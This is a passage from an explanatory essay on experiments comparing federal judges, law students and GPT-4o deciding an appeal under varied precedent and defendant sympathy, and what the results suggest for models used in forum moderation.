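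These results don't show that courts ignore precedent. Spamann and colleagues point to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision in which the US Supreme Court recognised same-sex marriage and which every American court has since respected. They argue that courts obey it because higher courts reverse judges who don't and because everyone agrees on what the decision stands for. Neither condition held in the laboratory, where the precedent came from the judges' own imaginary court, nobody would review their decisions, and two briefs disputed what the precedent meant. A forum that only shows its moderators old decisions is more like the laboratory than the American court system. Chen and Zhang's free verdicts are consistent with this explanation, since people who could overrule the past cases usually did no better than people with rules.

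### Law students and GPT-4o

Law students decided the appeal quite differently from the judges. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn compared 91 students from elite American law schools with 31 of the federal judges. The students' decisions depended on the precedent rather than the defendant's character.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) then repeated the American version with GPT-4o in the judge's place and found that the model behaved like the students.

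| Decision-makers | Effect of the precedent | Effect of the defendant's character |
|---|---|---|
| 32 US federal judges | None detectable | 45 points |
| 299 judges in seven countries | 5 to 6 points, not significant | 9 points, not significant |
| 91 US law students | Strong | None detectable |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detectable |

The last row is based on a different kind of evidence from the others. The results for the 32 judges are uncertain because they depend on which people happened to attend the seminar. A researcher can ask GPT-4o the same question any number of times, but the answers all come from one model, so repetition makes the result more precise but not more general. The experiment shows how GPT-4o treated one appeal on one legal question, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would treat a contract dispute the same way.

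GPT-4o may also have had an easier task. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), a response by a federal judge and a law professor, notes that the model's packet contained summaries of the trial judgment and the statute. The human judges had the full texts, which together with the precedent ran to some 54,000 words, far more than anyone can read in 50 minutes. With summaries, the precedent and the arguments about it would make up a larger share of what GPT-4o read.

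Posner and Saran also tried and failed to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They describe the attempts in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a blog post that Anthropic's model Claude drafted from their paper and they lightly edited. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The post attributes this to the model's architecture, but a few failed prompts can't show whether the cause was the architecture, the training, or the wording of the prompts.

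The failed prediction is the part closest to moderation, where the aim is to decide as a particular group would. GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of legal writing, which is mostly what judges say about their decisions. Someone who relied on that writing would expect precedent to matter most, as the law professors did. A moderation model that learned only from moderators' stated reasons might mispredict their decisions in the same way, which is a reason to show it the actual decisions.

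### Other cases and newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may behave differently. Some later work on models as judges uses other cases, including a car-accident case from an experiment in which the human judges' bias did not reappear. In that experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide the case. They varied the applicable law, whether it was a precise rule or a looser standard, and which party deserved sympathy. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions or that rules constrained judges more than standards did, and no evidence that sympathy mattered. Posner and Saran's contrast between human judges swayed by sympathy and a model that follows the law may therefore partly reflect the particular war-crimes appeal and the few judges who decided it in 2016.

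Researchers later gave the car-accident case to OpenAI's GPT-5. They kept Klerman and Spamann's definition of an error as any departure from the law, but cautioned that some departures may be legitimate. A standard such as "reasonable care" gives judges discretion, and using that discretion doesn't violate the law. A model that always reaches the result the experimenters call lawful therefore gets a perfect score, whether or not it exercised good judgment.

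A 2026 sentencing study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, has a similar problem. Its benchmark is a group of judges' average sentence, and every model came closer to that average than the judges did. The researchers take this as a sign that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately. But individual judges vary around their own average by definition, so a program that gave a middling sentence every time could also come closer to it than they did. The result is therefore better evidence that the models' sentences are uniform than that they are accurate.

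### Is it a merit to follow precedent closely?

Posner and Saran write in *Judge AI* that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did, and ask whether that makes it a better or worse judge.

The argument that GPT-4o's decisions were better begins with its equal treatment of Horvat and Vuković. The two men did the same things with the same knowledge, and the law makes their opinions and later careers irrelevant to guilt. If Horvat goes free and Vuković serves 27 years because judges dislike him, like cases have been decided differently. Vuković also can't appeal against the real reason, because nobody wrote it down.

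The blog post, however, argues that experienced judges are generally better at their job than students, so a model that resembles students probably lacks something that experience teaches, such as knowing when a precedent would produce an injustice. On this view, departing from precedent is part of good judging. Posner and Saran add in a bracketed note that they doubt there are many cases where rules should be applied strictly and emotion would only cloud judgment.

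The votes don't fit that argument well. A judge who thought *Šainović* unjust had the same reason to reject it for both men, but judges who discussed it rejected it only for Horvat. Perhaps some of them thought 27 years too harsh for a remorseful man and could reduce the sentence only by freeing him. That would be a humane motive, but not a reason to hold that he had committed no crime. Experience may teach judges when to bend the law, but it may also teach them to trust their sympathies, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

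A stronger defence of the judges is that the precedents were dicta from cases with different facts. The law allowed a judge to read *Vasiljević*, conclude that the remark did not settle the case, and uphold the conviction. If GPT-4o's decision changed with whichever precedent it received, it may have given a passing remark more weight than a careful lawyer would. A strong response to precedent is therefore not the same as following the law accurately. The disguised Perišić acquittal would make a better test, although the American materials that Posner and Saran used did not include it. A model that follows the law should reverse the conviction almost every time with that precedent and less often with *Vasiljević*. Reversing equally often with both would mean that the model was applying precedents without weighing them.

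Following precedents closely also makes decisions consistent only if everyone works from the same precedents. Suppose the bicycle forum's software shows Ana's copy of a model the carbon-fibre comment, which the moderators kept, and shows Ben's copy a similar comment that they removed. If the model follows whatever precedent it is shown, the two copies will reach opposite decisions on the brake-pad reply. A moderator who ignored precedents would have given the same answer both times.
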